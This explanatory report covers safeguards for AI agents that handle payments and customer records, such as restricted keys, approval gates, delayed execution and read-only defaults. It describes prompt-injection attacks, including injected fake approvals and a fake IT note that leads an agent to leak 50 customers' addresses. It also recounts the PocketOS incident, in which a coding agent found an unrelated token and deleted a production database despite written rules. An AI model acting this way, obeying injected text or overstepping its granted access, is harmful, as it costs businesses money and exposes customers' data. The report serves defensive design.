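# Read-only defaults, approval gates and kill switches for AI agents that handle payments and customer records

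## How an AI agent moves money or changes a customer record

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions by calling software tools. In customer service, agents look up orders, issue refunds, prepare payments and edit customer records, through the same software interfaces that staff and ordinary programs use. A mistake in this work can lose money or damage a record. Companies have five main controls for preventing such mistakes or containing them:

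- Read-only access lets an agent look up data but not change it or move money, and the system that holds the data enforces the restriction.
- Transaction simulation computes what a specific transaction would do, without letting it take effect.
- An approval gate is a point at which a system holds an action until an authorized person approves or refuses it.
- Limits on amount and rate cap the size of a single action and the number or total value of actions within a period (a cap over a period is a velocity limit).
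- A kill switch is a control outside the agent that stops it from acting further, whatever the agent does.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, already sells agents of this kind through Amazon Connect, its customer service platform for other companies. According to AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), an agent on the platform can look up an order, process a refund and update a customer record with no human involved. AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) describes a more cautious arrangement, in which the agent pulls the order history, calculates the refund and starts the return while a human representative deals with the customer.

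On 30 November 2026 AWS went further with Resolutions, a feature that keeps one agent on a case from start to finish. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that when a customer receives the wrong item, the agent verifies the order, confirms the error, generates a return address and issues the refund. AWS told the press that the agent passes a case to a human only if the refund exceeds a limit the company has pre-approved or the case needs human judgment. Clubic's *Avec l'IA d'Amazon, le service client devinera votre problème avant votre appel*, from 1 December, reports the same limit. Resolutions is roughly Level 1 on the 0-to-3 autonomy scale in *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on agents in commerce. At that level, the agent executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve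 the exceptions.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a $40 lamp in her $120 order, number 1182, arrived broken. The shop's software passes her message to an AI model, together with a list of the tools the model may use and the inputs each tool takes. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes "Issue refunds for a lost order" as an example of such a tool.

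The model needs the order details, so it outputs a tool call, which is a structured request from the agent to another system. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call consists of an ID, the name of the tool and the input for it. The shop's software reads the call, fetches the order and returns the result to the model. The model then outputs another tool call to refund $40 on order 1182. The loop continues until the model produces an ordinary answer for the customer.

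The model never touches the order system or the money. It emits a request, and the shop's code runs the operation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The exceptions are a few tools, such as web search, which Anthropic runs on its own servers, usually before the shop's software receives the response. A refund tool built on the shop's own systems is not one of these, so the shop's code always handles the model's request before any money moves.

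That code carries out the refund by sending a request to the shop's payment processor, such as Stripe. The request must include a credential, which is a key, token or password that a system accepts as proof that the sender may make the request. Stripe's *Create a refund* uses a secret key. A credential's scope is the set of operations it permits. For example, one key might permit only looking up charges, while another also permits refunds. The shop's software holds the key, and the model doesn't need to see it. Stripe cannot tell from the key alone whether a model, an employee or a thief wrote the request.

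Stripe then checks the request against the original charge. It rejects the refund if the shop has already refunded the charge in full or if the amount is larger than the part still unrefunded. The request can carry a reason (duplicate, fraudulent, or requested by customer), but it has no field for the shop's return policy, and Stripe cannot check whether the lamp was broken. If the reason is "fraudulent", Stripe adds the customer's card and email address to the shop's block lists. An agent that gave this reason by mistake could therefore make it harder for the customer to buy from the shop again, even as it refunded her.

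Once the request passes, Stripe draws the $40 from the shop's balance and submits the refund to the customer's bank or card issuer. The customer sees the credit about 5 to 10 business days later, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. By then the agent has already told her that the refund is on its way.

### Stages of a payment and operations on a record

A refund comes late in the payment process. First, the customer, or a program acting for her, gives an instruction to pay a certain amount. Her card issuer then authorizes the payment by agreeing to the amount and reserving the money. The shop captures the payment, often when it ships the goods. Settlement follows, moving the money between the banks and to the shop.

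The right remedy for an error depends on the stage. While a payment has authorization but the shop has not captured it, no money has changed hands, so there is nothing to refund, as WooCommerce's *How do I refund orders?* makes clear. The shop cancels the payment instead. After capture it has to send a refund, and Stripe keeps its processing fee on the original sale. (Payments also differ in how far anyone can reverse them.)

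A customer can also dispute a payment by asking her bank to take it back from the shop. For payments by bank debit, Stripe warns that a shop may pay twice if it issues a refund while the customer's bank opens a dispute. An agent that can see the customer's complaint but not the dispute could easily make this mistake.

An agent can perform five basic operations on customer records. It might read an order history, create a return case, update an address, delete a duplicate account or export a list of customers to a file. Export is more serious than an ordinary read because it creates a copy that the original system doesn't control.

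Changing a customer record can also misdirect money. Stripe sends refunds only to the original payment method, which protects card customers well. But some methods, such as Konbini (cash payment at Japanese convenience stores), have no built-in way to return money, so Stripe emails the customer to ask for bank details. The refund request can specify the email address. If an agent has saved a wrong address in the customer's record and the shop's software copies it into the request, the email may go to a stranger. The transfer may still fail if the name on the stranger's account does not match, but this check is a weak safeguard.

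### Where a control can sit

Because the model only proposes actions and other systems execute them, a company can put a rule such as "no refund above $500 without a person's approval" in the prompt, the agent's software, a gateway or the receiving system.

A rule in the prompt is an instruction to the model. OpenAI recommends using the prompt to describe when, and when not, to use each tool. This takes little work and influences what the model does, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) explain that a language model samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different results. Developers can make the output more predictable, but Davidovic and Tourpe argue that this still does not make it rule-bound in the way that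 authorization and settlement require. They would use the model only to work out what the user wants and leave the later steps to fixed rules. This is a design principle rather than a measured result, though it fits the way a refund request already works.

The agent's software can apply the rule in code after the model produces a tool call and before it sends any request to Stripe. In OpenAI's refund example, if the software already knows which order the customer is asking about, the developer should leave the order number out of the refund tool's inputs and have the code supply it. The model then cannot name the wrong order. The same code can compare the amount with $500. It should also add up the amounts across calls, because five refunds of $400 would each pass that check, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that a single response may contain several calls.

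A gateway is a separate server between the agents and the systems they call. A company with several agents can write the rule there once and keep the Stripe key there, so that no agent holds a copy. The gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it, so it doesn't cover an old script that calls Stripe directly with its own key.

The receiving system holds the money or the record, so only a control there covers every route to it. Stripe accepts refunds through its software interface and through its Dashboard, a website where staff can select many payments and refund them all in full. A $500 rule in the prompt, the agent's software or the gateway does not limit an employee using the Dashboard. It also might not stop an agent that has a tool for controlling a browser, which Anthropic also supports, if someone has left the agent a logged-in session. Stripe's own rule against refunding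 more than the original charge applies however the request arrives.

The drawback is that the shop can use only the rules that the receiving system offers and the data that it holds. Stripe has a record of what the customer paid but not of whether she sent the lamp back, so the shop has to check the return policy in its own systems. A shop that uses two payment companies also has to set its limits in both.

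### Three sources of error

Some errors come from the model itself. It may mistake the $120 total for the price of the lamp, or grant a refund that the return policy does not allow. Davidovic and Tourpe note that newer models produce fewer plausible but false statements, but that the risk remains.

Prompt injection is text in data the agent reads, such as an email or a support ticket, that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. A customer could add a line to her message that looks like a note from the shop's manager approving a full refund. Mao and colleagues trace how this kind of failure in the model's reasoning can lead to an unauthorized payment. Their survey concentrates on blockchain and software-to-software payments, so it supports the claim that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it happens in shops. The damage from card refunds is limited because an outsider cannot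 direct the money to his own card, though a dishonest customer can still get her money back and keep the goods.

Faults in the surrounding software can cause wrong refunds even when the model makes no mistake, so a better model would not prevent them. For example, an agent may correctly decide to refund $40 of a $120 charge. Stripe expects amounts in cents, so $40 is 4000, and code that skips the conversion refunds 40 cents. Code that omits the amount refunds the full $120, because Stripe treats a missing amount as a full refund. If the connection drops and the code resends the $40 request, Stripe may refund another $40 each time until the charge is used up, unless the code labels the repeats as one request.

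### An illustrative retailer

To compare the controls, every calculation from here on uses the example of an invented online retailer. Its agent issues 600 refunds a day, worth $27,000 in total. The calculations assume that 1% of refunds are wrong, that small and large refunds are equally likely to be wrong, and that the retailer loses the full value of each wrong one. All of these figures are illustrative, and the 1% is not an estimate of how often agents make mistakes.

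| Size of refund | Refunds a day | Average | Value a day | Wrong refunds a day | Value of wrong refunds a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 570 | $30 | $17,100 | 5.7 | $171 |
| $100 to $500 | 24 | $200 | $4,800 | 0.24 | $48 |
| Above $500 | 6 | $850 | $5,100 | 0.06 | $51 |
| All | 600 | $45 | $27,000 | 6 | $270 |

The retailer loses $270 a day, or $98,550 a year. Refunds above $500 make up 1% of all refunds but 19% of the money refunded, and a wrong refund of that size occurs about once every 17 days. Most of the loss comes from small refunds that nobody would think to double-check.

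A refund can be too small, late or missing, so counting only overpayments understates the harm. IBTimes UK's *Missing, Delayed or Double-Charged Refunds* covers a proposed $309.5 million settlement between Amazon and US shoppers over such failures. Amazon denies wrongdoing, and the lawsuit concerns its return practices, not AI.

The least realistic assumption is that errors are spread evenly. A model's misreadings may well be scattered across the day, but a software fault can repeat on every refund until someone notices, and an attacker who finds an injection that works will use it again. A fault that made every refund wrong for one day would put $27,000 at risk, as much as the retailer loses in 100 days at the 1% rate.

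## Which actions are destructive, and how to make them reversible

An action is destructive if the party that took it cannot fully undo its effect without unacceptable expense or effort. This depends on what the action does, not on the type of command the agent sent. Deleting a customer record is destructive if the system erases it immediately, but not if the system keeps it recoverable for a month. If only a bank or hosting company can reverse an action, and it may refuse, the action is destructive for the business using the agent, even if the bank or host later reverses it.

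An action is destructive if the company can't undo it. Many destructive actions are writes (changes to stored data), but many writes are harmless. If an agent adds a note to order 1182, for example, an employee can easily remove it. The amount of money involved is also a poor guide. A shop can release an $850 hold on a customer's card, but it probably can't recover a $30 refund sent to the wrong customer. Whether a company forbids an action is a separate matter of policy. A retailer might forbid its agent to change loyalty tiers, which any employee can change back, but allow it to issue refunds, which no employee can recall.

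*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rougher definition to classify tools in bulk. It counts a tool as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The researchers had AI models label a sample of tools, and two people checked 60 of the labels. In the few cases where the people disagreed with the models about whether a tool was destructive, the models had always labelled it destructive and the people had judged the action reversible or harmless. The models erred on the side of caution, but the disagreements also suggest that reversibility is hard to judge from a tool's code alone.

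### The four MCP annotations

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI agents to tools. A server offers the tools, and a client, the program that runs the model, passes the model's calls to the server. Since March 2025, server authors have been able to attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool. The MCP project's blog gives each label's default and an example of how a client could use it.

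| Annotation | What "true" means | Default | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool only reads data | False | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite, not just add | True | Warn the user first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

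A client that follows the defaults treats an unlabeled tool as one that may destroy data and is unsafe to repeat. According to MCP Blog (2026), an unofficial site, destructiveHint and idempotentHint are meaningful only when readOnlyHint is false. An idempotent tool can still be destructive. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives deletion as an example of an idempotent operation. The first delete removes the record, and a second does no further damage.

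A dishonest or careless author can label a tool read-only even though it deletes files, so the MCP specification requires clients to treat these labels (annotations) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The documentation for MCP's Java toolkit, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. A retailer can reasonably rely on annotations that its own engineers wrote for its own servers. The MCP project's blog recommends fixed technical controls instead of annotations for anything that needs a guarantee.

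*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%) had no labels. Server authors labeled either every tool on a server or none.

Most client software ignores the destructive label. Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits, and in 39 of them the label made no difference to the default behavior, because they either prompted the user regardless of the label or never prompted. Yao and colleagues then paired each program with each destructive tool in their sample and calculated the effect of prompting the user about any tool not labeled safe. The share of pairs in which the tool could run without human approval would fall from 74.9% to 5.4%. Users would also get many more prompts about harmless tools. Among tools that the researchers' filter had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive,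 the share of pairs in which the program prompted the user would rise from about 20% to 82%.

### Four hard cases

**Refunds.** A refund is destructive even though it only adds a record to the shop's database, because the money leaves the shop, which can then only ask the customer to return it or agree to a new charge. MCP's distinction between adding and deleting therefore does not match the definition of a destructive action. A tool author who follows the MCP blog's advice to set destructiveHint to false for additive operations could label a refund tool non-destructive in good faith. The label also applies to the whole tool, so a $5 refund and an $850 refund get the same one.

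Suppose a fraudster emails the retailer, posing as a supplier with new bank details, and the agent updates the supplier's record. If the system has kept the old account number, an employee can reverse the change before any harm is done, which happens when the next payment goes to the fraudster. The retailer can therefore protect itself by holding payments to any new account number until someone has called the supplier on a phone number already on file.

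**Merging two customer profiles** can be hard to undo. Suppose a mother and daughter share an address, and the agent concludes that they are one customer. The merged profile has one email address, one set of marketing preferences and a combined order history. If the system discards the originals, the retailer may be unable to tell who placed which order, and every new order makes the two customers' records harder to separate. Keeping both original profiles and a log of what moved makes the merge reversible, though it takes some extra storage.

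Exporting the customer list changes nothing in the database, so the export tool's author could label it read-only, and a client might then skip the confirmation. But the retailer cannot recall the file once it has reached an outsider, so any control has to act before the export. According to the MCP blog, a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can do. An agent that can search private data, read text from strangers and send messages has everything an attacker needs to steal that data.

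### Reversibility by type of payment

The rules for reversing payments vary by country and network, but the broad differences are fairly stable.

| Payment | Can the payer get the money back? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Often, through a refund or a dispute | The shop, or the card issuer under the card network's rules |
| Bank debit, which the shop collects from the customer's account | Often, especially if she did not authorize it | The customer's bank, under the debit scheme's rules |
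| Wire transfer | Rarely, once the recipient's bank has accepted it | Usually the recipient; the sender's bank can ask |
| Instant payment | Rarely, and the money arrives within seconds | Usually the recipient; the sender's bank can ask |
| Stablecoin transfer (a digital token tied to a currency such as the dollar) | Usually only if the recipient sends it back | The recipient, though some issuers can freeze tokens |

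Cards and bank debits let a business pull money from a customer, and the customer has ways to get it back under the rules for those payments. With wires, instant payments and stablecoins, the payer sends the money, and the transfer is usually final. Freezing a stablecoin stops the recipient from spending it but does not by itself return it to the sender.

These protections do little for a retailer whose agent pays out too much. The customer in the lamp example can dispute her $120 purchase, but the shop has no matching right to dispute a $40 refund it issued by mistake. The shop might be able to stop a payment that it has submitted but that has not yet settled, though an instant payment leaves almost no time to do so.

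The retailer can still choose how its agent pays. Store credit stays in the retailer's own system, and the retailer can cancel it until the customer spends it. A card refund at least goes to a card the customer used for the purchase. A bank transfer to an account number given in an email has neither advantage, so a company has good reason not to let its agent make such transfers, even for small amounts.

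### Ways to make an action reversible

Soft delete marks a record as deleted but keeps it recoverable for a set time. Delayed execution extends this idea to other actions. The system accepts an instruction now and carries it out later unless someone cancels it.

Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes how Railway, a cloud hosting company, built a delayed delete for storage volumes (the virtual disks that hold customers' data). When someone deletes a volume on Railway's website, the system first checks that the person is an administrator. It then records a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators. If someone cancels before then, the system clears the deletion time and restores the volume. Otherwise, it permanently destroys the data.

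The published code deletes the volume immediately unless the request asks for the delay, so the delay gives little protection when the caller makes the mistake. The code also accepts a signal to override the delay, so a company copying this design should make sure that the agent's credential doesn't allow it to send one.

The retailer could delay refunds in the same way. If its 600 refunds arrive evenly over 24 hours, it issues 25 an hour, worth $1,125. Suppose a software fault makes every refund wrong and the staff notice after six hours. Without a delay, the retailer has already paid out $6,750. With a four-hour delay, it has paid out only the $2,250 from the first two hours, and the staff can cancel the other $4,500. The delay helps much less with the six wrong refunds on an ordinary day. A customer who receives too much has little reason to report it, so someone has to look for those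 errors during the delay.

An authorization hold makes a charge reversible by reserving the money without taking it. For example, the retailer could send a replacement lamp at once and place a $40 hold on the customer's card until she returns the broken one. If the agent misunderstood her request, the retailer can release the hold without needing to issue a refund. Holds also expire, so the money is eventually released even if nobody notices the error. However, a hold ties up the customer's money or credit, and it may expire before she returns the lamp.

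Bookkeepers reverse changes to balances with compensating entries. To correct a mistaken $40 store credit, the shop adds an entry of minus $40 instead of deleting the credit, which preserves the history. Trofimov and Novikov warn against doing this before finding out whether the original action took effect. If the shop's software tries to add a $40 credit, gets no reply, and subtracts $40 to be safe, the customer may lose $40 of credit that she already had.

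A compensating action also cannot undo what other people have done in the meantime. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, a supplier acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws. Similarly, if the agent announces a refund that the shop then cancels, the customer may already have spent the money on another lamp. During a delay, the agent should therefore say that the refund is awaiting processing, not that it is on its way.

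Backups are the last resort for lost data, and they have to be stored where the same mistake cannot affect them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how a $124 billion Australian fund would have lost everything it stored with Google Cloud if it had not kept a backup at another company. The deletion also affected Google's copies in separate regions. A separate backup may still be incomplete. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) reports a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. Restoring an old copy can also erase correct changes made since.

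### Preventing duplicate refunds

When a connection drops and the shop's software resends a refund, preventing the duplicate is easier than reversing it. In the lamp example, two duplicate refunds would cost the shop $80.

An idempotency key is a unique label on a request that makes the receiving system carry it out only once, however often it is sent. When a shop's software requests a refund, it creates a key, saves it and sends it with the request. If the connection drops, the software sends the same request with the same key. The payment processor recognizes the key and returns the result of the first attempt instead of issuing a second refund.

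The idempotency key must identify the refund, not the attempt. Creating a new key for every retry gives no protection against duplicate refunds, and neither does creating one for every tool call, because the model may lose track of the conversation and call the tool twice for the same refund. A key based on the return case and the item prevents both kinds of duplicate. Retries should also reuse the saved amount, since the model may calculate a different one the second time. Processors may not keep keys forever, so the software should check whether the refund already exists before retrying an old request.

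### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which its customers relied on. Customer service agents handle the same kind of data, and the failure involved a credential and a missing undo, which any agent could encounter.

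The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, and found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know it also permitted deletion.

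One request to Railway's application programming interface (API) deleted the volume. Crane says that it took nine seconds and that Railway asked for no confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails.

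Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it lists the safety rules it broke. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. More importantly, Crane says the agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and these did not stop it.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The API deleted the volume immediately, although users had 48 hours to undo the same action on Railway's website. Abdelwahab does not confirm the nine-second figure.

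The two accounts differ on the token. Crane says that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower ones, down to a single project and environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both could be largely right. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, whereas Crane wanted one limited to a particular operation, such as managing domains. Only for third-party apps that log in on a user's behalf does Abdelwahab mention detailed permissions. When critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, as Information Age reports, that he had not given it access and that it had found the token. This is true of the agent's instructions, but the token was still on a machine where the agent could read it. (A read-only credential would have blocked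 the deletion.)

They also differ on the backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway keeps separate offsite disaster backups whether or not customers set up their own. Railway recovered the database, but Abdelwahab does not say which copy it used. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery and says the data was apparently restored in full.

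Crane wrote in his post that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. By then PocketOS was running again on the three-month-old backup, with large gaps in its data. His post therefore does not support the 30-hour outage that press reports often mention. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* uses that figure, as does OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary that leaves out the recovery. Computing puts the full recovery at two days.

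The deletion was destructive by the definition used here, even though the data was recovered, because PocketOS could not reverse it on its own and had to wait for Railway to find a way.

Railway has since extended its website's 48-hour soft delete to its API and also delayed the deletion of backups. A reply on Railway's behalf confirmed the API change to a customer, sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so 48 hours would have been ample.

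The fix makes it possible to undo the deletion of a whole volume, but not changes to the data inside it. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked the company to look for a disaster backup after a command removed tables from a live database (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The volume still existed, so a soft delete of volumes could not help. The retailer needs a way to undo changes to individual customer records.

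### The costs of delay

The delay before data is permanently deleted should depend on how long people take to notice an error. People notice a missing database within minutes. A wrongly merged customer profile may go unnoticed until a customer calls about an order weeks later, so the original records need to be kept for months.

Delaying refunds causes more trouble, because every customer waits. If the retailer held all refunds for a day, 594 customers with correct refunds would wait so that staff had a chance to catch six wrong ones. That day would be added to the 5 to 10 business days a card refund already takes. Some customers would write in again, and some would ask their banks to take the money back. With bank debits, the retailer could then pay them twice.

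Holding only refunds above $500 would affect six customers a day, but if a fault made every refund wrong for a day, $21,900 of the $27,000 would still go out immediately. Delaying all refunds by a few hours is probably better, provided an automatic check looks for unusual patterns during that time. The retailer also needs a kill switch that can quickly stop the whole queue.

Keeping deleted data can conflict with a customer's legal right to have it erased. European Union law, for example, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in many circumstances, and the company must act without undue delay. A soft delete that lasts 48 hours is much easier to reconcile with that duty than one that lasts a year. Erasing a record immediately is risky, though, because an agent may erase the wrong person's record or act on an impostor's request. A sensible compromise is to block all ordinary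 use of the record at once, keep it recoverable for a short fixed period and then erase it.

Restoring a backup can bring back customer records that the company has already erased. The company can keep a list of erased record numbers, with no other personal details, and delete those records again after every restoration. The agent should not have permission to edit that list.

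## Read-only access as the starting point

Under a read-only default, an agent starts with no power to change anything. It can look up order 1182 and work out that the customer should get $40 back, but it cannot send the refund. The company then grants each write permission separately, for a stated purpose.

According to Stripe's *Permissions reference*, the developer of a third-party app lists each permission the app needs, with an explanation, and an administrator of the shop's account must accept the list before using the app. A retailer can keep a similar list for its agents, recording who agreed to each permission.

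### Ways to enforce it

The methods below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What stops a write | How a write can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Only the model's compliance | The model makes the call anyway |
| Hidden tools | The agent's software offers the model no tool that writes | The agent reaches the same system with a browser or a command line |
| Filtered tool server | The server offers no write operations | A program bypasses the server and uses the key directly |
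| Restricted API key | The receiving system refuses the request | The agent finds a broader key |
| Database role | The database refuses the command | Someone has given the role too many permissions |
| Read-only copy of the data | The copy accepts no changes from the agent | The agent obtains a credential for the original |

PocketOS's agent had a written instruction against destructive commands and deleted the database anyway. Hiding the tools is better than relying on instructions, because the model cannot call a refund tool that the software doesn't have. But the software may still hold a key that permits refunds, and an agent that can run its own code may be able to use that key.

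Filtering the tools on a server applies the same restriction to every agent that connects to it. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a server with one general tool for reading data and another for writing it, so a shop can leave out the writing tool. From December 2026, the server also rejects full-access keys and accepts only keys that the shop has tagged as belonging to an agent or logins through OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to another without sharing a password.

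Stripe rejects any write request made with a read-only restricted key, whichever program sends it. A database role, which is an account with a fixed list of permissions, can protect records in the retailer's own database in the same way. An administrator can let the role look up orders but not change them.

A read-only copy of the database is safer still, because a mistake in the role's permissions cannot damage the original. But the copy can lag behind the live database, so an agent might miss a refund that an employee issued a few seconds earlier and propose the same one.

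### A refund agent's key

According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, the person creating a key chooses None, Read or Write for each resource, such as charges or customers. Every resource starts at None, and Write includes Read. Stripe recommends these keys over full-access ones, especially for AI agents. A key for an agent that issues refunds would look like this:

| Resource | Permission | Effect |
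|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Write | The agent can issue refunds |
| Charges | Read | It can see what a customer paid |
| Customers | None | It cannot read or edit Stripe's customer records |
| Payouts | None | It cannot send the shop's balance to a bank account |
| Webhook endpoints | None | It cannot make Stripe send notifications to a new web address |
| Everything else | None | No access |

Under a read-only default, the Refunds permission also starts at None, and the retailer changes it to Write only after the agent has proved reliable. Agentpedia, a site with guides to agent tools, recommends nearly the same key but adds Read for PaymentIntents, the Stripe records that track each payment from start to finish.

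Stripe may not separate refund permissions from charge permissions this neatly. Stripe's *API permissions reference* requires the write permission for charges to update or cancel a refund, and that permission also allows capturing an authorized payment. Violet, which connects online shops to payment providers, has listed Write on Charges as required for refunds in its *Stripe Scopes* since November 2024. But Lago, which makes billing software, lists Refunds as a separate permission in instructions from June 2026.

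The retailer can check whether refunds require Write access to Charges by creating the key in Stripe's test environment and trying a refund with Charges set to Read. If the refund works only with Write, a live key that can issue refunds could also collect money for goods the shop has not shipped. A gateway that holds the key and forwards only refund requests would prevent those charges.

Permissions for customer data are also broad. On Stripe, the permission that lets an agent correct a customer's email address also lets it change her account balance or delete her record. Stripe's MCP server lets an agent update customers but not delete them. The retailer can therefore use the server to narrow what the agent normally does and the key to limit the damage if the agent gets around the server.

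### An optional read-only mode

Few people choose read-only access when it is optional. GitHub, where programmers store and edit code, offers a read-only mode on its Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, and the MCP blog reports that about 17% of users enable it.

Some of the other 83% surely want their agents to change code, so the figure does not show that they all chose badly. The blog also gives no breakdown by type of work. Still, a company that makes read-only mode optional can expect many of its agents to run with write access that nobody chose. If each new key defaults to None, anyone who wants more permission has to act to get it.

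### The argument for starting read-only

The argument rests on three premises:

- Much of an agent's value comes from reading and drafting.
- The largest direct losses come from writes.
- A company can add a permission more easily than it can withdraw one after harm.

The usefulness of read-only access depends on the work. An agent can answer "Where is my parcel?" without changing anything. Sema4.ai's *Stripe*, a setup guide for an agent platform, describes a connection that reads customers and invoices but supports no writes, so at least one vendor considers read-only access worth offering. By contrast, Lago's software needs Write permission on six of its seven Stripe resources because it collects payments.

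Refunds fall in between. Suppose an employee needs five minutes to handle a refund alone but one minute to check and post an agent's draft. The retailer's 600 daily refunds would take 50 hours of staff time without an agent and 10 hours with drafts. Drafting would save 80% as much time as full automation. These times are invented, and the share would fall if checking took longer.

The claim about losses is true of money but much weaker for data. The $270 that the retailer loses each day comes entirely from refunds, so an agent that cannot issue refunds cannot cause that loss on its own. A leaked customer list doesn't reduce the retailer's balance that day, but it may lead to fraud and legal claims. The cost of a leak also has no set limit, whereas a refund cannot exceed the original charge.

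Adding a permission takes about as long as removing one, but a missing permission is easier to notice than an unnecessary one. If a restricted key lacks a permission, requests that need it fail, and Stripe explains in the error message what to add. An unnecessary permission causes no failure, so nobody has a reason to look for it. Removing it later may also break something that has come to depend on it. Lago warns that a key without the necessary write access will "silently break" payment collection.

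Stripe also describes the opposite approach of starting with broad permissions in the test environment and removing the ones that request logs show the software didn't use. This is compatible with a read-only default, because no real money moves in the test environment and the live key can still start with narrow permissions. Either way, a person rather than the agent should decide whether to add a permission after an error. PocketOS's agent responded to a credential problem by finding another token.

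Together, the premises make a good case for withholding write access at the start. They do not justify letting an agent read everything, so no access is a better starting point than read-only access.

### How reading can do harm

The main objection to a read-only default is that it treats reading as safe. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide to approvals for agents, recommends letting read-only operations go ahead without approval as a baseline. This can be a serious mistake for an agent that handles customer records.

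Suppose a fraudster emails the retailer about a late parcel. Below his question he adds what looks like a note from the IT department, telling the agent to look up the last 50 orders and include the names and addresses in its reply. The agent's read-only credential lets it read those records, and it sends the details in its reply. The fraudster now has 50 customers' names and addresses, although the agent changed no records and moved no money.

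This kind of prompt injection works only if the agent can access private data, read text from an untrusted source, and send information out. The Model Context Protocol blog credits Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, with naming this combination the "lethal trifecta".

A customer service agent has all three almost by definition, because it reads customer records, receives messages from strangers and replies to them. Data can also leak through channels other than email. An agent that can open web pages can put a customer's address into the URL it requests, and whoever runs that website can read it. An agent can also leak data by writing it in a support ticket note, if the customer can see the note.

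Researchers have demonstrated the attack using a malicious Google Calendar event description, a server that let the agent read the calendar, and a tool that ran code on the user's computer. According to the blog, users often combine tools from several servers in one session, so they can easily create this dangerous combination.

AWS's baseline provides some protection because it calls for stricter approval of external communications, and an employee might notice 50 addresses in a reply about one parcel. But every reply to a customer is an external communication, so the retailer's staff would have to approve 600 replies a day even if each refund involved only one. Restricting what the agent can read would probably take less work.

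### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Thieves can also use an agent's read access without going through the agent. Many companies had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for websites, to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connection relied on OAuth tokens.

*Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott, reports that attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole Drift's tokens. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of what the attackers did next. From 8 August to at least 18 August, they used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially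 affected organizations.

The attackers first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a company's system. They then retrieved the records, and one published query could return up to 10,000 support cases at once. Afterwards they searched the data for passwords and access keys to other systems, including AWS. Support cases are a good place to find passwords because people paste them in when they ask for help.

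On 20 August, 12 days after the theft began, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token. This stopped the attackers from using those tokens again but could not recover the data. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, according to Krebs on Security (2025), did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens. Customers who read it had little reason to start replacing the passwords in their support cases.

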